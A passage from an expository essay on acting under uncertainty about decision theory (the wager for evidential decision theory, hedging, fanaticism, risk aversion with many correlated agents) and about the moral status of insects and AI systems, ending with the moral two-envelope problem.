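| Take only box B | 10 lives saved | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. Under EDT, taking one box is better by 9 lives, because it indicates that she will save ten people rather than one. Under CDT, taking both is better by 1 life, because it adds a dose whatever is in box B. If her credence is 1% in EDT and 99% in CDT, and she weights each difference by her credence in the theory, one box has 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 in its favour and two boxes have 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should take both.

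Now suppose that n agents, including her, face this problem and all choose alike. Under EDT, her taking one box indicates that 9n more people will live. Under CDT nothing has changed, because she has no influence on the other agents. She should take one box when

0.01 × 9n > 0.99 × 1, or n > 11.

With twelve such agents she should therefore act on a theory that she thinks is 99% likely to be wrong. The number rises as her credence in EDT falls, and it is larger if the others are only slightly correlated with her:

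| Credence in EDT | Agents who always choose alike must exceed | Others needed if her choice makes each 1 percentage point more likely to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | any |
| 1% | 11 | more than 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 111 | more than 11,000 |
| One in a million | 111,111 | more than 11 million |

MacAskill and colleagues use a predictor that is right 99% of the time, which lowers the evidential gain from 9 to 8.8 lives. At 1% credence in evidential decision theory (EDT), either the stakes under EDT must then grow by a factor of 11.25 or the decision-maker needs 1,025 weakly correlated agents. MacAskill and colleagues think there are probably far more. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future human lives, and they expect some of those people to approach such problems much as the decision-maker does.

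The argument works only for altruists. Someone who wants the cure for herself gains nothing from doses that strangers find in their boxes, so correlation doesn't raise her stakes. The argument also applies beyond EDT. A person unsure whether to follow CDT or FDT could reason the same way, since under FDT she would also take account of agents who decide as she does.

Treutlein suggests there may be a similar wager for ECL, given any nonzero credence in EDT. The case for that wager is weaker if, as DiGiovanni thinks, agents are much more correlated with those who share their values. But this doesn't weaken the wager about the cure and may even strengthen it, because an altruist can hope for more from counterparts who share her values.

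### Should an unsure agent hedge?

The wager assumes that an agent who doesn't know which theory is right should hedge by taking account of how much is at stake under each. One could reply that she should do what the correct theory requires, whether or not she knows which theory that is.

MacAskill and colleagues test this reply on two variants of Newcomb's problem, both with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. In one, box A holds $980,000, and box B holds a million dollars or nothing. Taking both boxes then has the same expected value under EDT as taking only box B, $990,000, but is better by $980,000 under CDT. So even someone who is 90% confident in EDT should presumably take both. In the other variant, box A is empty. Taking both boxes gains nothing under CDT and costs $980,000 under EDT, so someone who is 90% confident in CDT should take only box B. Neither theory alone can explain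 both answers, since the two choices are equally good under EDT in the first case and under CDT in the second.

These variants are easy because, under one of the theories, one option sacrifices nothing. Two harder cases involve a perfect predictor, doses of the cure and a stick of gum. In the first, the transparent box contains the gum, and the opaque box contains either a million doses or nothing. Most people would leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains either nothing or another million doses plus the gum. Taking both boxes seems much better here, since it loses only the gum under EDT and saves a million more people under CDT. CDT favours two boxes and EDT favours one in both cases, so the difference in what seems right must come from the stakes.

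Their last example is a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and the agent will forget its contents after choosing. If she should simply follow the correct theory, she shouldn't buy the book, because under either theory she would do better by making the right choice at once and keeping the $5. Not buying it seems reckless when up to ten lives are at stake.

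The examples make it plausible that stakes should matter, but they rely heavily on intuition and don't establish that an agent should multiply stakes by credences. In a study by MacAskill and colleagues, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. This shows that people are sensitive to stakes, but not that they should be. *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) used the same idea of hedging to develop new arguments for preferring CDT. The two conclusions are compatible, because someone can find CDT more plausible and still act on EDT when more is at stake under EDT.

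Hedging also leads to a regress. To hedge between CDT and EDT, the agent needs a second-order theory about how to combine them, and she should presumably be unsure about that too. Under one such theory, she should act on whichever first-order theory she finds most likely, so she would take both boxes at 99% credence in CDT. To weigh this theory against hedging, she needs a third-order theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues don't solve this problem, and conclude only that if one ought to hedge, one should generally do as EDT recommends.

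### One scale for both theories

An agent can compare stakes across theories only if the theories share a unit. Finding such a unit is a well-known problem for people who are unsure about morality. If one moral theory requires killing one person to save five and another forbids it, neither theory provides a way to compare the importance of saving the five under the first with the importance of the prohibition under the second.

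The problem is easier here because CDT and EDT differ only in which probabilities an agent should use when maximizing expected value. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the same values in both calculations, so a saved life is worth as much to an altruist if EDT is correct as if CDT is correct.

One objection is that this choice of scale decides the matter in advance. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians want the highest average. Suppose the scale gives the two theories equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant. In a world with n people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare then counts for n times as much under the total view. Anyone who hedged between the theories would nearly always side with the total view, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the scale.

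MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. They imagine an agent whose boxes contain money for charity, $10,000 in box A and possibly $20,000 in box B. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the amounts and always chooses as she does, but gives his money to an organization that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT, taking both boxes is still better by $10,000. Under EDT, taking one box would be better by $9,600 without the twin, but he halves that to $4,800.

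This reply shows that EDT doesn't win automatically. But MacAskill and colleagues also say that cases like the evil twin's are "few and far between", so in practice EDT would win about as regularly as the total view does. The better defence is that EDT would win because of an empirical belief about how many agents are correlated with her. If evidence showed that hardly any were, the same scale would favour CDT.

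### Agents who pull the other way

The wager also fails if the effects of the correlated agents' choices cancel out. Some agents might be anti-correlated with the altruist, so that her taking one box is evidence that they take two. Others, like the evil twin, might choose as she does but with opposite aims.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the anti-correlated agents outnumber the correlated ones, taking both boxes becomes the better choice under EDT, and the stakes are again much higher under EDT than under CDT. An altruist who is nearly certain of EDT would then take both boxes.

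The appeal to coincidence isn't enough by itself, because her decision depends on what she expects rather than on the actual numbers. Suppose she thinks helpful counterparts are equally likely to outnumber harmful ones by a million or to be outnumbered by a million. She is certain that the numbers differ, but the two possibilities cancel in her calculation. Her choice therefore gives her no reason to expect more lives saved elsewhere, and under EDT she is left with only the 9 lives at stake in her own decision.

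She therefore needs some reason to think that one side is more likely to have the majority. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that she would have to be special for most agents to be anti-correlated with her. She also knows that at least one agent, herself, decides as she does and shares her aims, and evolution probably gives many creatures a preference for happiness over suffering. Even modest reasons like these are enough, because if one side outnumbers the other by a million, raising her confidence that it is the helpful side from 50% to 51% is worth 20,000 additional correlated agents to her.

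### How small a credence is enough?

With a large population, the wager applies even to people who almost completely reject EDT. Suppose that 1% of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people face similar problems, and that one altruist's choice makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to choose the same way. This is equivalent to a trillion perfectly correlated agents, so she should take one box if her credence in EDT is greater than about one in nine trillion.

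This resembles Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a mugger promises a victim an astronomically large reward for his wallet. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but if he maximizes expected value and the reward is large enough, he has to hand over the wallet. In the forum discussion *Meta decision theory and Newcomb's problem*, a commenter asked whether anyone who hedged between decision theories would be vulnerable to such a mugging, since at least one of the theories would be.

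Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the same difficulty for people who hedge between moral theories, and finds no satisfactory solution for those who hedge by maximizing expected value. One proposal is to cap how much any stakes can count, but then large differences disappear near the cap. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory on which 100,000 units are at stake and 51% in a rival on which 10,000 are at stake. If the cap is 100, both count as about 100, so she has to follow the rival. She should also be unsure whether a cap is appropriate. If she hedges about that too, the view without a cap will tend to determine her choice because more is at stake under it. Baker cites the wager as a model for this kind of reasoning.

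Another proposal is to rescale the theories so that those with equal credence always have equal influence. Baker objects that this ignores stakes. Someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding views on famine relief and Dudeism, a religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* whose main teaching is to take it easy, would have to give them equal weight. Baker leaves open a more drastic answer, that an agent should follow the correct decision theory even if she doesn't know which it is. This would rule out fanaticism, but also any hedging, including the wager.

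An infinite universe makes the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the expected value of each option within larger and larger regions around the agent. The stakes under EDT keep growing while those under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for its recommendation to win. This rule's ranking of two options can depend on where people are, even when the same people are equally well off under both. MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that those who don't want most infinite worlds to be incomparable will probably accept some rule that supports the wager.

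Most people don't need to go to such extremes, though. In the 2020 survey, 21% of decision theorists chose one box. A causal decision theorist who gave their view even a 5% chance of being right would need only three perfectly correlated agents, or a little over a hundred weakly correlated ones, to justify hedging. Doing so isn't fanatical. The complaint does apply to someone who keeps following EDT after her credence in it has become negligible, and MacAskill and colleagues don't say at what credence she should stop.

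### From one gamble to a near-certain average

Suppose an altruist who accepts EDT can either save one person for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so she will take it if she is risk-neutral, meaning that she considers only the expected value. If she is risk-averse, she may prefer the certain rescue. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, argues that accepting EDT commits an altruist to risk neutrality in practice.

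Suppose that many agents face similar choices and decide as she does. Under EDT, she isn't really comparing one certain rescue with one gamble. She is comparing a world in which they all make the certain rescue with a world in which they all gamble, and the second world is much less risky than a single gamble:

| Agents who choose alike | People saved per agent if all gamble (mean and standard deviation) | Chance that gambling saves more people in total |
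|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 ± 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.5 ± 0.47 | 83% |
| 100 | 1.5 ± 0.15 | 99.96% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 ± 0.05 | Virtually 100% |

This is the law of large numbers, which also lets an insurer predict its total claims without knowing whose house will burn down. The standard deviation, which measures how much the average typically differs from 1.5, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents. With a thousand agents, gambling is almost certain to save more people, so even a very cautious altruist has little reason to refuse.

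Wilkinson applies this to the two main theories of risk aversion. In the first, each additional life saved adds less to an agent's utility than the one before. If her utility is the square root of the number saved, the certain rescue is worth 1 and the gamble is worth ½ × √3, or about 0.87, so she declines the gamble. If she has one partner whose decisions are perfectly correlated with hers, the two certain rescues are worth √2, or about 1.41, and the two gambles are worth ½ × √3 + ¼ × √6, or about 1.48, so she accepts.

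In the second theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. She might, for example, square that chance. A single gamble is then worth 3 × ½² = 0.75, and she declines. With three agents, the chances of saving at least three, six and nine people are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so the gambles are worth

3 × [(7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)²] = 3.09,

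compared with 3 for the certain rescues. She accepts.

Long odds require many more agents. One of Wilkinson's examples is a roulette wheel that saves 38 people if it lands on one of its 37 numbers, and nobody otherwise. It saves only slightly more than one person on average, and about 140,000 agents would have to spin it to have a 95% chance of saving more people than by playing safe.

Some forms of risk aversion persist over any finite number of repetitions. Suppose an altruist's utility from saving v people is 1 − 2⁻ᵛ. If n agents play safe, her utility is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and if they all gamble, her expected utility is 1 − 0.5625ⁿ. The first is always larger, so she never gambles. For her, an almost certain improvement doesn't outweigh the slight chance of a disastrous total. Wilkinson also finds exceptions in Buchak's theory, for agents who treat certainty as quite different from near certainty.

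These exceptions disappear if infinitely many agents are correlated with her. On a standard way of comparing infinite worlds, the world in which they all gamble is then better with probability 1, and no one would prefer a world that is certain to be worse. An altruist who isn't sure that the universe is infinite can still refuse to gamble, but only if her utility has an upper limit or she ignores small probabilities. Wilkinson thinks either attitude would have to be extreme to make a difference, since well-supported theories of cosmology imply an infinite universe.

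### What has to be independent

Wilkinson's argument requires the following assumptions:

1. The altruist compares her options by their moral value and counts distant people as much as nearby ones.
2. Moral value adds up, so that the value of a world is the sum of the good and bad things in it.
3. A great many other agents face choices with similar odds and stakes. More of them are correlated with her than anti-correlated.
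4. The results of their gambles are independent of one another, or nearly so. If there is some dependence, it must fade towards zero between agents who are farther and farther apart, and the variance of each gamble must be finite.

The outcomes of the agents' gambles must be uncorrelated with one another. Their choices must be correlated, but not necessarily perfectly. If a million agents each become 1 percentage point more likely to gamble, about 10,000 of them will gamble who would otherwise have played safe. Together they will save about 5,000 more people, give or take 150.

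An evidential decision theorist might try to avoid this conclusion with the tickle defence. The altruist can perhaps already feel how much the gamble attracts her, so choosing would give her no further evidence about what other agents choose. Wilkinson replies that agents also resemble one another in how they respond to their feelings, and the altruist learns how she responds only by choosing. This reply is reasonable, and with enough agents even a little extra evidence would suffice.

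The fourth assumption is the weakest. Suppose the altruist's gamble is an untested drug that has a 50% chance of working. If it works for her patients, it will work for everyone's, because the chemistry is the same everywhere. When n agents use it, they save either 3n people or nobody, so the risk is as great for a million agents as for one. With square-root utility, the gamble's expected utility is about 87% of that of playing safe, whatever the value of n, so she declines.

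Partial dependence has a similar effect. If the results of any two gambles have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.75, half that of a single gamble. Wilkinson relies on Sergei Bernstein's extension of the law of large numbers, which allows for dependence that fades, and argues that what happens here tells us less about what happens in more distant places. That is plausible for accidents such as the weather or the spin of a wheel. But distance doesn't weaken the connection when the outcome depends on a law of nature, the truth of a mathematical conjecture or whether insects can suffer. Many of the gambles that altruists worry about combine both kinds of uncertainty, and only the local kind averages out. Wilkinson has therefore shown that an altruist who follows EDT shouldn't be cautious about local luck, but she can still be cautious about facts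 that neither she nor her counterparts know.

An altruist may refuse the wager because she doesn't want to give up a guaranteed dose of the cure to bet on evidential decision theory (EDT), which is 99% likely to be false. Adding more correlated agents increases what they would all gain if EDT is correct, but it can't spread her risk, because EDT is either correct for all of them or for none.

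## Weighing the interests of beings whose moral status is uncertain

An altruist can be unsure which beings she can help, as well as how her choice will turn out. An insect may feel pain when crushed, or it may feel nothing. Many philosophers think that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough for moral status. Someone who doesn't know whether insects are sentient therefore doesn't know whether they have interests that she should weigh against a human's.

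She can't ignore the problem on the grounds that each insect would count for very little, because small weights add up. A being's moral weight is how much its interests count relative to a human's, if it has moral status. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) puts the number of insects at about 10¹⁹. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together have the same capacity as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. Even a 10% chance that this is right would give insects over a hundred times the expected weight of humanity.

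The same problem arises for AI systems. The essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* gives a probability of about 70% that an AI system could have moral status, and finds it plausible that people will create such systems on a scale comparable to humanity. It defines a digital mind as a system with enough evidence of moral status to deserve some consideration, even if it turns out to feel nothing. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient in a coma can still suffer shouldn't give him a drug that would be agonizing if he can.

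### How small a chance counts

Sebo and Long (2023), in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, argue that people should give at least some weight to any being with a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. People already treat other risks this way. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, but the chance of hitting someone is still a reason not to drive. Sebo and Long chose a high threshold to be generous to sceptics. Philosophers who think it permissible to ignore tiny risks usually put the cut-off between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

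"Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030" concludes that some AI systems will meet its threshold for moral consideration, a 0.1% chance of being conscious, by that year, because denying this requires extreme confidence about very hard questions. Suppose someone is 90% sure that consciousness requires a living body and, independently, 90% sure that AI systems will lack some other feature it requires. That still leaves a 1% chance that they will be conscious, ten times the threshold.

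A being that passes the test is entitled to some consideration, but the test doesn't settle how much. Under an expected value rule, an agent multiplies the being's interests by the probability that it has moral status, so a 10% chance gives it a tenth of full weight. Under a precautionary rule, the agent assumes that any harm with a non-negligible chance will happen, and so gives the being full weight. Sebo and Long don't choose between these rules, although a being at their threshold would get a thousand times as much weight under the precautionary rule.

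An agent may find that the risk from a particular act is small enough to ignore. If a being has a one in forty chance of having moral status, and an act has a one in forty chance of harming it if it does, the chance that the act harms a being with moral status is one in 1,600, which is below the threshold for taking a risk into account.

### The cost of including too many

The usual argument for caution is that treating a sentient being as an object may cause it terrible suffering, while treating an object as sentient only wastes some effort. Danaher, in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (2023), objects that people who argue this way rarely add up the harms of the second mistake. People who spend time and money on machines that feel nothing have less left for humans and animals that do feel.

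Some people hope that concern grows with use, as a parent's love does when a second child arrives. Danaher replies that the number of hours in a day doesn't grow. He also cites a study in which Joshua Rottman and colleagues had about 1,000 US residents place relatives, strangers, parrots, rainforests and other entities at different distances from the centre of a circle of moral concern. A third of the participants put animals or parts of nature ahead of stigmatized groups of humans. The total concern participants expressed was the same however they distributed it, which suggests that concern for one group comes at the expense of another. Danaher acknowledges that this is one study with an unrepresentative sample. The study also measured where people put things in a diagram, which is weak evidence of what they would give up for them.

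Danaher tentatively concludes that granting moral status to too many artificial beings may be a worse mistake than granting it to too few. People can try to avoid both mistakes by not building machines whose status is in doubt, although he isn't sure anyone could stop them from being built. Insects already exist, so this option isn't available for them.

Sebo and Long reply that people are probably more prone to underestimate the moral status of other beings than to overestimate it, since people benefit from treating them as objects. They think underestimating it is generally more harmful too. But they agree that both mistakes are serious, and recommend discounting uncertain interests and looking for policies that benefit both humans and other beings.

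The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Danaher considers whether to grant machines something near human status, including a right to exist, and says that his case is much weaker for a low degree of status. Sebo and Long would be satisfied if the interests of these beings counted at a heavy discount. Even then, including them could place a large burden on humans if there were enough of them. For example, a hundred billion AI systems that each counted for a tenth of a human would together outweigh everyone alive.

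### What caution leaves open

Two recent books, both reviewed by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, argue for caution. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and enough evidence to design precautions for it. He counts all adult insects as candidates. He argues that people should take "proportionate" precautions to protect candidates, and that panels of ordinary citizens should decide what is proportionate. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo suggests that humans might eventually have a duty to devote most of their resources to other beings.

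Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that both authors stop short of what their principles imply. Cities kill enormous numbers of insects, yet no citizens' panel would consider razing London a proportionate response. If a panel gave each species seats according to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience, it would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every representative of humans. One of the reviewers is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles.

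They also point out that caution doesn't determine which mistake to avoid. Given some evidence that fish feel pain, a cautious policy could ban some kinds of fishing to avoid hurting fish, or wait for better evidence to avoid restricting people's liberty. It also isn't always clear when a policy is more cautious than ordinary expected value reasoning. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is justified by expected value alone, since the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is distinctively cautious, because the expected loss is only 5.

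Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, note that nearly everyone opposes taking excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but that the practical implications depend on what counts as excessive. The 2021 framework uses four neurobiological and four behavioural criteria to decide when the evidence about an invertebrate warrants precautions. In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for clearer distinctions among forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies.

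Clatterbuck, in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, draws such a distinction with an example. A donor can raise the value of 100 million farmed shrimps' lives from −0.01 each to 0, or the value of 1,000 human lives from 10 each to 50. The chance that shrimp are sentient is 10%. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 for the shrimp and 40,000 for the humans, so a risk-neutral donor helps the shrimp. A risk-averse donor may have any of three attitudes:

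- She may especially want to avoid the worst outcomes. She then favours the shrimp even more strongly, because in the worst case 100 million of them are suffering.
- She may especially want to avoid achieving nothing. If she squares the chance of making a difference, the shrimp option is worth only 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and she helps the humans.
- She may dislike relying on badly grounded probabilities, in which case she helps the humans or pays for research on shrimp.

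Clatterbuck doesn't say which attitude is best. The conflict is greatest for animals whose sentience is most in doubt. When the donor can also help a million chickens that have a 90% chance of being sentient and whose lives would improve from −1 to 1, helping them ranks first under expected value and the first two attitudes.

### An illustration with many choosers

These arguments are about what one person or one society should do. The discussion below applies the earlier results about correlated agents to the same problem, using an illustrative example with invented numbers. Conclusions about the example are inferences unless credited to someone.

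An agent can either gain a certain benefit of 1 or spare 1,000 animals from harm. There is a 20% chance that the animals are sentient. If they are, sparing each one is worth 0.01, so sparing all of them is worth 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If they aren't, sparing them is worth nothing. The expected value of sparing them is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the certain benefit.

Now suppose that N agents, including her, face this choice and all choose alike. Under EDT, taking the benefit indicates a total value of N, and sparing the animals indicates an expected total of 2N, so the ratio is still 2 to 1. Correlation mattered in the wager on EDT because it raised the stakes under EDT and left them unchanged under CDT. Here it multiplies the value of both options by N, so a risk-neutral altruist has no reason to change her mind.

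She does have a reason if she cares more about herself than about strangers. Suppose the sure benefit is a pleasure that she values at 5 if she has it and at 1 if a stranger does. Under CDT she takes it, because sparing the animals is worth only 2 to her. Under EDT, taking it is worth 5 + (N − 1) to her and sparing the animals is worth 2N, so she should spare them if N is greater than 4. She gives extra weight only to her own pleasure, while the number of animals at stake grows with each chooser.

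### One fact for everyone, or many separate facts

Risk aversion can also change the ranking, and then it matters whether the 20% describes one uncertainty or many. An agent who wants to avoid achieving nothing might square the chance of doing better than that. If she is the only chooser, she values sparing the animals at 0.2² × 10 = 0.4, so she takes the sure benefit of 1.

Suppose first that all N agents are deciding about the same kind of animal, so either all of the animals are sentient or none are. If the agents all spare the animals, they have a 20% chance of doing 10N units of good and an 80% chance of doing none. She values this prospect at 0.4N and the sure benefits at N, so she should still take the benefit, however many agents choose as she does.

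Suppose instead that each agent is deciding about a different kind of animal, and that each kind independently has a 20% chance of being sentient. Some of the agents will then probably do some good. With five choosers, sparing the animals is worth about 5.2 to her, compared with 5 for the sure benefits, so she spares them. The chance that sparing the animals does more good in total rises quickly:

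| Agents who choose alike | If sentience is one fact for all | If it is a separate fact for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 62% |
| 100 | 20% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% | Virtually 100% |

Wilkinson's argument that EDT makes an altruist risk-neutral in practice applies to the right-hand column but not to the left-hand one, because it requires any dependence between outcomes to fade with distance.

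If one kind of simple nervous system can't produce feelings on Earth, it presumably can't produce them in another galaxy. So if there is an 80% chance that animals with such nervous systems feel nothing, then even in an infinite universe there is an 80% chance that infinitely many agents gave up a real benefit to spare animals that felt nothing.

In many cases, the chances that different species are sentient are probably partly correlated. Clatterbuck considers a donor who spreads his money over five species, each with a 10% chance of being sentient. If these chances are independent, the donor has about a 41% chance of helping at least one sentient species. But if the species inherited sentience, or the lack of it, from a common ancestor, the chance may be little more than 10%. Even for animals on different planets, which have no common ancestor, the chances are not fully independent, because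 the same theory of consciousness is true of them all.

The illustration can include both kinds of uncertainty. Let t be the probability that the correct theory allows simple animals to be sentient at all. If it does, suppose that each agent's animals independently have a chance of 0.2/t of being sentient, so that the overall probability stays at 20%. With many choosers, sparing the animals then does about 2N/t units of good if the theory allows it, and none otherwise. An agent who squares the chance of success values this at

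t² × 2N/t = 2tN.

She compares this with N, so she should spare the animals when t is greater than a half.

| Chance that the theory allows sentience | Chance for each agent's animals if it does | Value of sparing them, per chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0.4 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 100% | 20% | 2.0 |

Two people who agree that the animals have a 20% chance of being sentient can therefore disagree about whether to spare them, because one doubts that such simple animals could feel anything and the other doubts only that these particular ones do. This difference in their reasons wouldn't matter if each person were the only one choosing.

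An agent who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes spares the animals in every version. If not sparing them would cause 10 units of harm if they are sentient, taking the benefit has a value of −9 if they are sentient and +1 if they aren't. She multiplies the 10-unit difference between these outcomes by the square of the 80% chance of the better one, so she values taking the benefit at −9 + 0.64 × 10 = −2.6, compared with 0 for sparing the animals. With more independent choosers, the value of taking the benefit moves closer to its expected value of −1 per chooser, which is still worse than 0.

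Correlation can also affect someone who ignores small risks. In Sebo and Long's example, an act has a one in 1,600 chance of harming a being with moral status, so an agent with a threshold of one in a thousand may ignore the risk. Suppose that 100 agents act alike, and that each act's chance of doing harm is independent if the beings do have moral status. The chance that at least one of them does harm is

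1/40 × [1 − (39/40)¹⁰⁰] ≈ 2.3%,

which is far above the threshold. The chance can't exceed 2.5% however many agents there are, because that is the chance that these beings matter at all. This extension goes beyond Sebo and Long's example. A causal decision theorist would reject it, since her act adds only its own small risk.

### When the number of choosers depends on the answer

So far N has been the same whether or not the animals are sentient, but it might differ. Suppose that 1,000 agents choose alike if the animals are sentient, and 3,000 if they aren't. The expected total from sparing the animals is 0.2 × 10 × 1,000 = 2,000. The expected total from taking the benefit is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 2,600, so now even a risk-neutral altruist should take the benefit. She should do so whenever the number of agents who choose alike would be more than 2.25 times as large if the animals weren't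 sentient as it would be if they were.

The effect can also favor sparing the animals. If they have only a 5% chance of being sentient, sparing them has an expected value of 0.5, less than the benefit's value of 1, so a lone agent takes the benefit. But suppose there are 3,000 choosers if the animals are sentient and 1,000 if they aren't. If all the choosers act alike, sparing the animals is worth 0.05 × 10 × 3,000 = 1,500, and taking the benefit is worth 0.05 × 3,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 1,100. In both cases, the hypothesis with more choosers gets more weight than its probability alone would give it.

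Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 on tails, has the same structure. Agents who care about their total gains would pay up to two thirds of a pound for it, because tails creates two of them. Wilkinson also considers an altruist who is unsure how many correlated agents exist, but there the number of agents is unrelated to which option is better.

The step depends on such a connection. One might exist if brains that feel tend to evolve into brains that reason. A universe where feeling arises easily, even in insects, might then contain more agents who wonder how to treat insects. But this is speculation, and a biologist could just as well suppose that reasoning evolves without feeling. If the uncertainty is purely moral, there is no connection, because whether sentience is enough for moral status doesn't affect how many agents there are.

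An agent who reasons this way must also avoid counting the number of agents twice. Some philosophers think that she should assign a higher probability to hypotheses on which more agents like her exist. In Armstrong's case, that would raise her probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3. If she also counted the gains of both agents, she would pay up to 80 pence, which is more than the policy is worth. She should make only one of these two adjustments.

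### Other agents' concern for the animals

An agent who is certain that the animals feel nothing may still have a reason to spare them, because Oesterheld's compromise between distant agents counts what the other cooperators care about, even if the agent doesn't care about it. Luca likewise had a reason to serve beings he believed felt nothing.

In the illustration, the agent should spare the animals only if agents who care about them have a large enough share of the total weight. Let s be that share, and suppose that all the cooperators value the sure benefit at 1. If the agents who care are certain that the animals are sentient, they value sparing them at 10, so sparing them is worth 10s in the compromise. The agent should then spare the animals if s is more than 10%. If those agents think the chance of sentience is only 20%, they value sparing the animals at 2, and s must be more than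 50%.

The probability she assigns to the animals being sentient matters less here than it did before. If she contributes only a tiny part of the total weight, changing her mind about them hardly changes the compromise. But if most of the agents who have studied the question believe that such animals are sentient, she should probably be less certain that they aren't.

All of this assumes that the case for ECL holds up against the doubts that Buhler and DiGiovanni raised.

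### The two-envelope problem

The illustration measures everything in human units, with a benefit to each animal worth 0.01 of a benefit to a human, and that choice of unit can determine the answer. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the difficulty with a case from the writer Brian Tomasik. An altruist can help one human or two elephants by the same amount. She thinks it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human and that animals count in proportion to their neurons. The case assumes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, so the two elephants are worth two humans on the first view and half a human on the second.

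| | If all count equally | If neurons determine weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two elephants, in units of one human | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| One human, in units of two elephants | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

By the first row she should help the elephants, and by the second she should help the human.

The name comes from a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and a player picks one at random. She reasons that the other envelope is equally likely to contain half or double the amount in hers, so switching would give her 1.25 times that amount on average. But after switching, she could use the same reasoning to justify switching back. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, she has $20 when switching halves her money and $10 when switching doubles it. She is equally likely to lose $10 or gain $10, so on average she gains nothing. Her mistake was to treat the amount in her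 envelope as a fixed unit when it differed between the two cases.

The effect is larger in the illustration with 1,000 animals. If there is an 80% chance that the animals are worth nothing, measuring a human benefit in animal units would mean dividing by zero. So suppose instead that in those cases sparing each animal is worth 0.0001. Sparing all of them is then worth 10 times the sure benefit with 20% probability, and a tenth of it with 80% probability. In human units, sparing them is worth

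0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08,

which favours the animals by about 2 to 1. In units of what it is worth to spare the animals, the benefit to the human is worth

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.02,

which favours the human by about 8 to 1. The probabilities and the possible ratios are the same in both calculations.

Shiller argues that the human unit should be held fixed, at least for the Moral Weights Project, an attempt by the research group Rethink Priorities to estimate animals' capacities for welfare. People know from experience how bad a headache or a pricked finger feels, but they don't know how brain size and behaviour are related to feeling in other species. Someone with a migraine who learns the true ratio of human to chicken suffering shouldn't feel any better or worse, but she should revise her view of how much chickens suffer. With the human unit fixed in the elephant case, the value of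 helping the human is the same under both hypotheses and the value of helping the elephants varies, so the correct figure is 1.25 in favour of the elephants.

This answer is convincing when the uncertainty is about facts. It requires that people can reliably tell how good or bad their own experiences are, and the project assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. If the altruist is instead unsure which moral theory is true, her own headache may not provide a common unit. One theory might count only suffering, while another might give special importance to rational choice. Tomasik thinks that no common unit exists in such cases. Shiller is more hopeful about theories that are fairly similar, but agrees that comparing very different ones may be like asking how many euros equal 80 degrees Fahrenheit. MacAskill and colleagues avoided this difficulty in the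 wager because CDT and EDT can use the same values for outcomes.

Multiplying every value by the number of correlated agents doesn't solve the two-envelope problem, because it leaves the ratios unchanged. Correlation also adds a complication when the agents belong to different species. If each agent holds the value of its own kind's experiences fixed, agents who reason in exactly the same way will use different units. Suppose that humans and a distant species each think the other's experiences are equally likely to matter twice as much as their own or half as much. Each then values a benefit to the other at 1.25 times the same benefit to its own kind.

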